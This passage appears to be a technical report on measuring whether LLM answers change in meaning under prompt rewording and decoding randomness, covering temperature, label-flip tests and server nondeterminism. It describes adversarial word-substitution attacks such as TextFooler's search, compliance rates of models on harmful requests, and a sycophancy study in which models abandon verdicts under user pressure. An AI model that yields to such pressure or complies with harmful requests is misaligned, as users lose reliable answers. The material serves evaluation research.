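# Measuring whether generated text changes in meaning under prompt perturbation and decoding randomness

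## What does it mean for generated text to change?

A user who sends a large language model the same request twice will usually get two different responses. A slightly altered request, such as one with a typo or a politer opening, will usually produce another. Often the differences are harmless, such as a synonym or a new sentence order, but sometimes the advice changes. To find out whether altering the request changed the meaning of the response, an evaluator must determine whether the responses differ in meaning and whether the alteration contributed to that difference.

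Semantic drift here means a change in the meaning of a model's answers, rather than their wording, between two conditions, such as an original and an altered prompt. To measure it, an evaluator first needs to understand what a model produces when it "answers".

### From one prompt to many possible answers

The prompt is the text that a user sends to a model. The model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the size of that vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. At each step, the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses these probabilities to pick the tokens that make up the text.

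Aboulalaâ compares the usual way of choosing tokens at random to throwing a dart at a line. The line has length one and is divided into pieces, one for each candidate token, each as long as its token is probable. The token the dart hits is added to the text, and the process repeats with a new line for the next position. The most probable token has the longest piece, so it comes up most often, but not always. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token.

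Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the model samples a token. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.84 and 0.16, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.60 and 0.40. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable token, which is why "temperature zero" means the same thing as greedy decoding. In their survey of decoding methods in *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that taking the best token at each step does not guarantee the most probable text overall, because a less probable first token may lead to a much more probable continuation.

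The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Under fixed settings, a prompt therefore has an output distribution, which gives the probability of each text the model may produce. A single answer is one draw from that distribution.

Products of this kind shrink fast. If the leading token had a probability of 0.45 at every step, the text made up of nothing but leading tokens would turn up about once in 2,900 draws at a length of ten tokens, and an ordinary answer runs to hundreds. So exact repetition is rare whenever there is a dart. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent two small models the same prompts twenty or thirty times each and counted the distinct answers. At a temperature of 0.7 the distinct answers came to 98.7% of the runs for both models. This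 is baseline variation, meaning how much answers differ when someone runs the same prompt again with nothing changed. (Some of it survives even at temperature zero, where Nicholson still found distinct answers amounting to 24% of the runs for one model and 9% for the other; the causes lie partly in the machinery that serves the model.)

Nicholson also altered the prompts, swapping in synonyms or rephrasing them while keeping their meaning. A deliberate change to the input, such as a typo, a paraphrase or an added sentence, is called a perturbation. At temperature 0.7, the share of distinct answers was 100% after the perturbation. It was already 98.7% with the original prompts, so it could not rise enough to show the perturbation's effect.

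### Wording, meaning and action

Counting distinct strings fails for a more basic reason too. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give a pair of answers to a question about treatment:

- "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested"
- "We suggest targeted radiation therapy"

The strings differ, and the model may well give them different probabilities, but a patient learns the same thing from both. Word overlap, a common rough measure, is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. For these two sentences, it is three out of seven, or 0.43. Adding "not" to the first sentence reverses the recommendation, but the overlap with the original is five out of six, or 0.83. The amount of change in wording is therefore not a reliable measure of change in meaning.

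The probabilities of different wordings can also change while the probabilities of their meanings stay the same. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a clinical system for which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same state of the patient. Under one prompt, the two phrases have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. Under a rewording that carries the same information, they have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, so anybody who compared only the top answers would report a change, but the total probability that the system calls the case urgent is 0.60 under both prompts.

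Generated text can also change in what it would lead a reader to do. Two answers can differ in meaning but lead to the same action, as when one mentions migraine and the other a sinus infection, but both tell the user to see a doctor today. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests medical chatbots on the action their answers communicate. A second model reads each free-text answer and codes that action as one of four: ask for missing information, look after yourself and monitor your symptoms, get non-urgent care, or get urgent care. The paper's opening example shows why this coding is difficult. A user writes only that they feel dizzy. The chatbot tells them to sit down and sip water, then to call an ambulance if any of a long list of symptoms applies, and only at the end asks the questions that would determine which advice fits. Each statement may be sound, but it is unclear what the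 user would do after reading the reply, and the same content in a different order could plausibly lead them to act differently.

Programming is a cleaner case because a computer can check the action. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) altered the prompts for coding tasks step by step, first by masking the function's name and then by substituting jargon. It scored how far the model's explanation of its code moved from the one it gave for the unaltered prompt. Of the explanations that changed enough for a human reader to notice, more than half still accompanied code that passed the original tests.

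The kind of change an evaluator should care about depends on how the text will be used. A publisher with a house style may care about wording. For medical advice, wording hardly matters, and there is a strong case for scoring the recommended action directly. However, this requires a list of possible actions drawn up in advance, which open-ended questions often don't have. Meaning is a level between wording and action, and most methods for measuring drift are designed to detect changes in it.

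### Two other things called semantic drift

The literature uses the term "semantic drift" loosely. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) notes that the term has had many meanings and applies it to decline within a single long text. The researchers had language models write biographies, split these into individual facts, and found that the correct facts tend to come first and the incorrect ones later. They did not compare outputs from different versions of a prompt.

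Other authors use "drift" to mean a change in the model. *SAHOO* (2026) calls the distance between a model's baseline response and its response at a later stage of self-improvement "semantic drift". *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) warns of "model version drift", which happens when a provider replaces the model behind a service while the customer's code stays the same. (The same paper uses "semantic drift" as linguists do, for shifts in word meanings over decades.) This report covers differences between a fixed model's answers to two prompts, not decline within a text or change between model versions.

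The problem of baseline variation does carry over, however. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version again and reported how often its answers differed (2.8% and 7.0%). Without such a figure, a reader could not tell how much of a difference between versions came from the update.

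The usage in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) is closest to the one in this report. They reword a prompt while keeping its intent and measure the distances between the answers. One of their examples asks first for "a brief explanation" of an MRI result for a junior physician, and then for a walk through the scan "as if I were a medical trainee". They suggest that the second answer might contain hedges or cautions that the first lacks. But these might also appear if the first prompt were run again, so the distance between one answer to each wording includes ordinary variation between runs.

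### Sensitivity as a gap between distributions

Rauba and colleagues get around this by changing what the comparison is between. Write S(x) for the output distribution that a system S produces for a prompt x, and x′ for the perturbed prompt. The sensitivity of the system to the perturbation is then

d( S(x), S(x′) ),

where d is some measure of discrepancy between two distributions that is never negative. Single answers do not appear in the definition at all. If the two distributions are the same, the perturbation had no effect, however different any two particular answers may look.

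The definition leaves d open, and the choice of d determines whether a change in wording counts as an effect when the meaning stays the same. One simple option is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For Dixon's two phrases, one probability falls by 0.25 and the other rises by 0.25. If the rest of the distribution stays the same, the distance is 0.25 when the phrases are treated as separate strings and zero when they are first pooled by meaning.

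Pooling by meaning would be straightforward if someone could write out the distribution, but there are too many possible texts. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L texts of length L. Even with ten thousand tokens, the low end of Aboulalaâ's range, there are 10^400 possible answers of a hundred tokens, and an evaluator would need the probability of each one and a judgement of what it means. Most are gibberish with almost no probability, but the sensible texts alone are still far too many to list. The evaluator therefore samples some number of answers from each prompt and uses them to approximate the two distributions. Rauba and colleagues use a permutation test to assess whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain.

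### Why one answer from each prompt shows so little

An invented example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. A user describes a symptom and asks what to do about it. The model words its answers in countless ways, but every answer means one of two things:

- A: see a doctor today.
- B: wait a few days.

Under the original prompt, the answers mean A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Under a rewording that gives the same facts, they mean A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.4, and the effect is serious because the advice most users get changes from A to B.

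If an evaluator sends each prompt once and compares the answers, they differ in meaning 58% of the time, because the original gives A and the rewording B with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the original gives B and the rewording A with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the evaluator instead sends the original prompt twice, the answers differ 42% of the time, because A then B and B then A each have a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

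A perturbation that reverses the usual advice raises the rate of disagreement from 42% to 58%, so comparing two single answers mostly picks up chance variation. An evaluator who concludes that the rewording changed the answer whenever the two disagree would raise a false alarm 42% of the time when the rewording has no effect, and would miss this reversal 42% of the time. If an effect of this size and no effect were equally likely beforehand, seeing the two answers disagree would raise the probability of an effect from 50% to 58%.

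Smaller effects are harder to detect, because the gap between the two rates is the square of the shift in probability. Here, a shift of 0.4 produces a gap of 16 percentage points. If the rewording had only moved the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.6, answers to different prompts would disagree 46% of the time, and repeats of the same prompt would disagree 45% of the time on average.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, so one answer from each prompt is enough for a comparison, but it shows only which answer is more probable. If the choice between A and B depends on a single token, a fall in the probability of A from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the output from A to B, just as a much larger fall could. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't change the output at all. Users of a chatbot that samples its answers would still be affected by that change, because they get answers from the whole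 distribution.

Collecting more answers per prompt does help. If the evaluator asks three times and takes the majority, the original prompt yields A with probability 0.784 and the rewording yields B with the same probability. Majorities from different prompts then disagree 66% of the time and majorities from the same prompt 34%, a gap twice as wide as before. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took majorities of three in a test close to a real version of the A/B example. They rewrote patients' descriptions in a more colourful or more anxious tone, or changed or removed the patient's gender, and asked five models whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. They then kept only the cases in which the majority recommendation of practising physicians stayed the same after the rewrite. In these cases, the physicians'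 accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points on average, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and by 13.0 for the open model Qwen2.5-32B. Because answers that went from wrong to right cancel out answers that went from right to wrong, the share of recommendations that changed could be larger than the change in accuracy.

Real baseline variation can also be as large, relative to the effect of interest, as in the invented case. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 three times each, both through the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface that researchers use. They listed the clinical concepts in every answer, such as diagnoses and tests, and measured the overlap. Answers to the same question overlapped by 0.615 between the website and the interface, and by only 0.653 when they came through the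 same route. The route made a statistically detectable difference, but most of the mismatch was already present between repeated answers through the same route.

Repeating the unchanged prompt is one baseline for measuring change, but there are others. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. They could have used repeats of the original prompt to test whether the swap affected the answers at all, but paraphrases brought them closer to learning whether gender affected the answers more than an arbitrary edit would.

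## How does this differ from testing whether a classifier's label flips?

Researchers were making small edits to inputs and checking how the outputs changed before chatbots existed. They developed this method on text classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The evaluator runs the classifier on a text and on a near-synonymous version, then compares the two predicted classes. A label flip occurs when they differ. Much of the vocabulary for measuring semantic drift comes from this test, as do some practices that work poorly for generated text.

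### The test on classifiers

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state the test formally. For a classifier F and a text X, an altered text X′ is a successful attack if

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is a floor that the experimenter sets. The floor is there to exclude edits that change what the text means, since a classifier ought to respond to those. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts.

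Their program, TextFooler, searches for such edits. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's confidence depends on it. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, drops those that are a different part of speech or push the sentence below the similarity floor, and tries the rest. It stops if a replacement flips the label. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and goes on to the next word. In one review, it flipped the label by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully".

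On IMDB film reviews averaging 215 words, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. It cut the accuracy of an LSTM, an older kind of network, from 89.8% to 0.3%.

These figures come from a search that queried BERT 1,134 times per review on average. Jin and colleagues also changed the same share of words in a set of shorter reviews but chose the words at random. BERT's accuracy then fell from 86.0% to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when TextFooler chose the words. An attack success rate therefore shows how often a search can find a damaging edit, and is much less informative about how often an ordinary edit does damage.

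*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a testing toolkit that doesn't use the search. Its invariance test applies one kind of label-preserving change to many inputs and counts how often the prediction changes. In commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, swapping two neighbouring letters caused failures in 5.6%, 10.2% and 10.4% of cases. Replacing one place name with another caused failures in 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8%. The tester doesn't need to know the right label, because the test only compares predictions with each other. This property is worth keeping when testing generated text, because open-ended questions rarely come with an answer key.

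### Were the harmless edits harmless?

A label flip is evidence against the classifier only if the edit preserved the text's meaning as well as the similarity score suggests. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, checked this for TextFooler and three other word-substitution attacks. TextFooler succeeded against their BERT classifiers on 85% of news articles and 90% of Yelp reviews. They showed crowdworkers 100 substitutions from each attack, with the surrounding words, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 their agreement that the change preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

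Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every substitution in it is valid. If a share p of substitutions is valid and they are independent, an attack with i substitutions is valid with probability p^i. At p = 0.24, this is about 6% for two substitutions and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the numbers of words that the attacks changed, they estimated that about 4% of successful attacks were valid for TextFooler and about 1% for the worst of the four methods. Their headline figure, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning, comes from these estimates. They acknowledge that substitutions are not independent, but they expect that assuming independence overstates the share of valid attacks, because a reader who sees several doubtful changes together is less likely to accept them.

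Jin and colleagues had reported much better results for TextFooler. Their raters put original and altered film reviews in the same class 92% of the time and scored their similarity at 0.91 out of 1. Hauser and colleagues attribute the difference to how the texts were presented, because people who compare two long texts that differ in a few words tend not to examine those words.

The standard for judging edits may also explain part of the gap. If an edit changes what a review says but leaves it just as unfavourable, a sentiment classifier that flips has still made a mistake. Some of the attacks that Hauser and colleagues reject are therefore still evidence against the classifier. With generated text, however, even a small change in the prompt's meaning can justify a different output. If an edit changes a detail of the patient's symptom, different advice may be the right response.

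The similarity floor also allowed more change than it appeared to, because TextFooler compared each new version of a text with the previous version, so small changes could add up. When Hauser and colleagues kept the same floor but compared every version with the original, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

### A criterion for models that write

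Translation systems are harder to test than classifiers because their output is text rather than a label. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li et al., 2019) proposes that a perturbation should preserve the meaning of the source sentence but destroy the meaning of its translation. A good system should translate two sentences with the same meaning into sentences that also share a meaning, so a perturbation that meets this criterion exposes a fault.

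Their formula needs two similarity scores between 0 and 1. Write x for the source sentence and x̂ for its perturbed version. The source similarity s_src(x, x̂) measures how much of the source meaning survives the edit. On the target side, y is a reference translation, y_M is the model's translation of x, and ŷ_M is its translation of x̂. The target similarity s_tgt compares each of the model's translations with the reference. The relative score decrease is

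d_tgt = [ s_tgt(y, y_M) − s_tgt(y, ŷ_M) ] / s_tgt(y, y_M),

or zero if the perturbed input gives a translation that scores at least as well as the original one. Dividing by the original score makes languages comparable: a fall from 0.60 to 0.30 counts the same as a fall from 0.40 to 0.20.

The success of the attack is the sum

S = s_src + d_tgt,

and the threshold is 1. S exceeds 1 exactly when d_tgt is greater than 1 − s_src, that is, when the target side has lost more than the source side. Suppose an edit leaves a source similarity of 0.85, and the translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.24. Then d_tgt = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60 and S = 1.45, so the attack succeeds. If the same damage to the translation had taken an edit that left a source similarity of only 0.30, S would be 0.90 and the attack would fail.

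Accounting for how much the source sentence changes can alter which attack looks stronger. In one French-to-English system, replacing words with whichever substitutes did the most damage lowered translation scores by 25.6% on average, and scrambling letters inside words lowered them by 23.6%. But the source sentences kept a similarity of 0.743 to the originals under substitution and 0.866 under scrambling. Adding the proportional drop in score to the source similarity gives 0.999 for substitution and 1.102 for scrambling, so only scrambling exceeds the threshold of 1.

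Two of their examples show how much the result depends on the similarity score. They used chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters and agreed with human ratings better than the two alternatives they tried. In the first example, scrambling three words reduced the output for a whole sentence about lawsuits to "de plus." The source similarity was 0.81 and the decrease 0.84, so S was 1.65. In the second, scrambling two words in "C'était en Juillet 1969" changed the output from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The new output omits the month, but the decrease is zero because it overlaps with the reference ("This is from July, 1969.") at least as much as the original output did. The source similarity is only 0.54, although most French readers would still understand the scrambled sentence. Both errors make the attack look weaker than it was. A better similarity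 score could replace chrF without any change to the criterion.

The sum has its own weakness, because an edit that ruins half the source meaning still succeeds if the translation loses 60% (0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1). Adding the two numbers also treats a tenth of a point lost in French as equal to a tenth lost in English, though the scores may not be on the same scale. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers and offer S for cases that need a single number.

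They also note that the framework covers classification if s_tgt becomes a zero-one score and the threshold changes accordingly. Let s_tgt be 1 if the predicted class is correct and 0 otherwise. Then d_tgt is 1 if the classifier was right before the edit and wrong after it, and 0 otherwise. A flip from right to wrong therefore gives S = 1 + s_src, which passes the original threshold even if the edit rewrote nearly the whole text. Requiring S to be at least 1 + ε restores Jin and colleagues' similarity floor.

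### Degrees of meaning and a line to draw

Unlike labels, which either match or don't, generated answers can differ in meaning by degrees. Michel and colleagues gave their human raters a six-level scale, on which 2 means "some key information is different" and 3 means the key information is the same but the details differ. In the medical example, "See a doctor today, or tomorrow if there are no appointments" lies somewhere between A and B, which a zero-one score can't represent.

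With generated text, the evaluator must decide how large a difference counts as a change, and the result can depend heavily on that threshold. A classifier normally comes with a fixed rule, which is to choose the class with the highest score, and the same rule applies in testing and in use. In one exception, Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a "neutral" class from research models trained only on positive and negative examples, so they assigned it to probabilities between one third and two thirds.

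*A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, 2023) counts an attack as successful if it cuts a translation's BLEU score by more than half. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. By that rule, the attack succeeded on 72% of English-to-French sentences with one system. On a smaller sample, more than 90% of attacks cut the score by more than 30%, so a looser rule would have given the same attack a much higher success rate.

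Each text in a classification dataset has one correct label, but a sentence has many good translations, and switching from one to another can lower the score against the one in the dataset. A request for advice about a symptom may have no reference answer at all. The evaluator can instead compare the answers to the perturbed prompt directly with the answers to the original, as an invariance test does with labels, but must then judge whether the answers have the same meaning. This comparison measures change, not correctness, so a bad answer that becomes a good one counts as drift.

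The classifier test also requires judging only whether the inputs are similar, because comparing two labels is trivial. With generated text, the outputs must be judged for similarity too, and that judgement can be wrong even when the first is right. If each judgement is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time.

### One label or a range of answers

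A classifier also computes probabilities, and TextFooler uses them to guide its search. The flip test can ignore them because users see only the predicted class, which is always the most probable one.

The label-flip test ranks changes in the wrong order when a chatbot samples its answers. As with greedy decoding, the test reports a flip when a rewording lowers the probability of "see a doctor today" from 0.51 to 0.49, but not when a rewording lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55. This is correct for a classifier, because only the first rewording changes the label users get. But when the chatbot samples its answers, the first rewording means that, on average, two fewer users in a hundred are told to see a doctor today, while the second means forty fewer are.

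*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same objection to testing with greedy decoding, particularly for models trained to forget private or dangerous information. A model that reveals a secret in 5% of sampled answers can pass a test of its most probable answer, but someone who asks a hundred times has a 99.4% chance of getting the secret at least once.

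A flip rate also depends on how close the model is to undecided on the test questions. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a model that answers questions about medical images flipped on 114 of 861 predictions when the questions were paraphrased. The model's uncertainty, measured from a single run, was higher for a flipped item than for a stable one about 82% of the time.

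Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same pattern when a user disagrees with the model's answer. They asked ten models for moral verdicts 21 times per question, to see how settled each model was, and later had a user state the opposite opinion. They isolated the effect of that opinion by subtracting the flips that occurred without it. The effect was about 40 percentage points larger on questions where a model's verdicts had been split than on those where all 21 agreed. Two test sets could therefore give the same model very different flip rates simply because one contains more hard questions.

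Searching for a flip causes more trouble when answers are sampled. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests models that answer yes/no questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if any one of its paraphrases changes the answer. This is a reasonable worst-case measure with greedy decoding, but with sampled answers it would count flips that no paraphrase caused. In the medical example, the original prompt gives A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Even if paraphrasing had no effect, at least one of five paraphrases would disagree with the first answer 88% of the time, and at least one of ten would do so 98% of the time. A search as long as TextFooler's would almost always find a flip in such a model, even if it only resubmitted the original prompt.

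### Sorting the text into classes

Evaluators can avoid most of these difficulties by turning the text back into labels, as *CARE-Bench* does by coding medical replies into four recommended actions. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) offer a version with statistical guarantees in *Responsiveness Verification*. They define responsiveness as the probability that a model's output falls in a chosen set of target outputs. They sent harmful requests to four language models, had a judge model decide whether each free-text response complied, and tested whether the compliance rate was below 40%.

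Cheon and colleagues' test assumes that the rate is 40% or more, and rejects that assumption if the sample contains implausibly few compliant answers. At the usual 5% error level, the smallest sample that could reject it is six answers, none of them compliant, since 0.6 to the sixth power is 0.047. A modest sample is enough for a model whose rate is well below 40%. For one that complied with 22.7% of the unaltered requests, they calculated that 79 samples would give a 95% chance of a clear result. For the models with the highest compliance rates, they needed more than 2,000.

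A compliance rate includes the randomness of sampling in what it measures instead of treating it as a nuisance, so it captures the shift from 0.95 to 0.55 that a flip test misses. It also removes the need to interpret a similarity score such as 0.81, and it is meaningful to someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

Comparing a rate with a fixed threshold doesn't measure how much the rate changed. If the threshold is 40%, a perturbation that raised compliance from 5% to 35% would leave it below the threshold despite a sevenfold increase. To measure drift, an evaluator would have to estimate the rate under both prompts and compare them.

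The choice of classes also affects how stable a model appears. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests through four small models, 20 times each, changing only the temperature and the random seed. A judge model labelled every response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. The most common label covered 55% of the responses, so the request was unstable under Larsen's 80% cut-off. Merging "partial" with "comply" would raise that share to 90% and make the request stable.

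The labels include the judge's errors. For one model, Larsen found that 32% of requests changed label with one judge and 27.3% with another, although both judges labeled the same responses.

In *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) looked for small edits to a source text that changed the sentiment of its translation. In one example, the edited review is still bleak, but its French translation means something like "light and moving", and the sentiment classifier rightly gives it a new label. In another, the translation is correct and the classifier is wrong. To screen out errors like the second, they required both a confident new label and low similarity between the translations before and after the edit. The method therefore still needs a similarity score and a threshold, which sorting into classes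 was supposed to make unnecessary.

Even with perfect labels, a flip rate adds together changes that an evaluator may want to keep apart. Huang and Zhang point out that it counts a model that corrects itself and a model that gives in to pressure alike. (*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separates the directions by giving one probability that a right answer becomes wrong under paraphrase and another that a wrong answer becomes right.)

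Reducing each text to a label discards all differences between texts with the same label. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave twelve models 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, and used a second model to extract the choice from each free-text response. The extracted choices matched a human reader's on all 50 responses they checked. Most models nearly always made the same recommendation when asked ten times. When the researchers paraphrased the cases for three models and restricted the output to the choice itself, the choice differed from the usual one in fewer than 9% of trials, compared with 3% when they reran the original wording.

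On average, the free-text responses mentioned 86% of the ethical considerations at stake and gave the two sides equal weight before stating a choice. Paraphrasing the prompt could lead a model to write three paragraphs instead of one about the dangers of a treatment and still recommend it. The flip rate would be zero, but a patient who read the longer warning might well refuse the treatment.

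## Why do answers vary when the prompt stays the same?

Most of the variation between repeated answers is deliberate, because the decoder chooses tokens at random. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic adds some more, even at temperature zero. An evaluator can usually control the random choice through the decoding settings, but the rounding is harder to control because it depends partly on which other requests the server is handling at the time.

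### Randomness by design

A model first gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. At temperature T, a token i with logit z_i gets the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling.

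If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the leading token has a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, dividing by T turns the logits into 4 and 2, and the leading token's probability rises to 0.88. At T = 2, the logits become 1 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 0.62. Only the gap between the logits matters, so logits of 102 and 101 would give the same three probabilities.

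The formula does not work at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that software usually treats that setting as a special case and switches to greedy decoding.

Many systems also discard improbable tokens before sampling one. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service program choosing its next action looks up the order with probability 0.637, passes the case to a human with 0.202, asks for clarification with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.76 and that of passing the case on rises to 0.24. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales in the same way. With p = 0.9, the top two options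 reach only 0.839, so asking for clarification is kept too, and the three probabilities become 0.65, 0.21 and 0.14.

Top-p sampling keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few of them. At a temperature of 0.5, looking up the order and passing the case on have a combined probability of 0.956, so a cut-off of 0.9 also excludes asking for clarification. The output distribution therefore depends on both the decoding settings and the prompt. If a company runs this program at T = 1 with no cut-off, about one customer in fifty would have their request denied at this step, but an evaluator who tests it with p = 0.9 would never see this happen.

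The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. If the seed and all the probabilities stay the same, the sampled text repeats exactly. Using the same seed for an original prompt and a perturbed one does much less to make their answers comparable, because once one answer contains an extra word, the same random numbers determine unrelated choices in the two texts.

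Even a little randomness at each token adds up over a whole answer. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of departing from the most common wording. The chance that a 100-token answer matches that wording throughout is 0.99^100, or 37%, so 63% of answers differ from it somewhere. At 300 tokens, 95% do. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so two answers that have diverged seldom return to the same wording.

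How much this changes the meaning depends on where the texts diverge. In the symptom example, a single token might decide between "see a doctor today" and "wait a few days", while the other tokens affect only the phrasing. Nearly every pair of answers would then differ in wording, but only 42% would differ in their advice.

### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, asked five models each multiple-choice question ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On a navigation task, GPT-4o wrote exactly the same response all ten times for 46% of the questions, but it chose the same option all ten times for 99.6%. On college mathematics, it did not write the same response all ten times for any question, and it chose the same option all ten times for only 50%. Accuracy on some tasks differed by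 up to 15% between runs.

These models ran on commercial services. When Atil and colleagues ran one of them, Llama-3-8B, on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, its output was identical every time. This suggests that the variation comes from how services run a model.

Computers keep a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A language model performs enormous numbers of such rounded additions, in binary, to compute its logits.

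In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He argues against a common explanation for the changing order, that a graphics processor splits each sum among many cores and combines the parts in whatever order the cores finish. The operations that a language model needs to produce text rarely combine numbers this way. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave results identical to the last bit.

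According to He, the order of the additions changes because the batch size changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. More traffic means larger batches, so the numbers for a prompt sent at noon may be added in a different order than those for the same prompt sent at night. The server would produce the same outputs every time if it received the same full set of requests. But each user sees only their own request, so the output appears to them to vary at random.

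Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found a pattern that fits this account. The model's preferred tokens never changed when they ran a text alone twice, but sometimes changed when they ran it in a batch. The changes in the logits had exactly the same statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, as one would expect if the software added numbers in the same order for all three sizes.

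Rounding changes the output of greedy decoding only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. In one small model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the two highest logits were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3% of positions overall. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, tested five models on mathematics and programming tasks and found changes at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. These chances accumulate over an answer, as they do with sampling. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, 78% of 300-token answers would change somewhere.

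### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The lab then reran the test with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

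The first divergence barely changes the meaning, since Queens is part of New York City. It also accounts for little of the variety, because only 8 completions took the "New York City" branch. At least 72 of the 80 distinct texts therefore took the "Queens" branch and diverged later. Those later differences could be in phrasing or in what the biography says about Feynman's work. The experiment counted distinct strings, which was enough to test whether the new kernels made the output repeatable, but it did not measure how many biographies with different meanings were among the 80 texts.

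### Number formats, stored results and lucky tests

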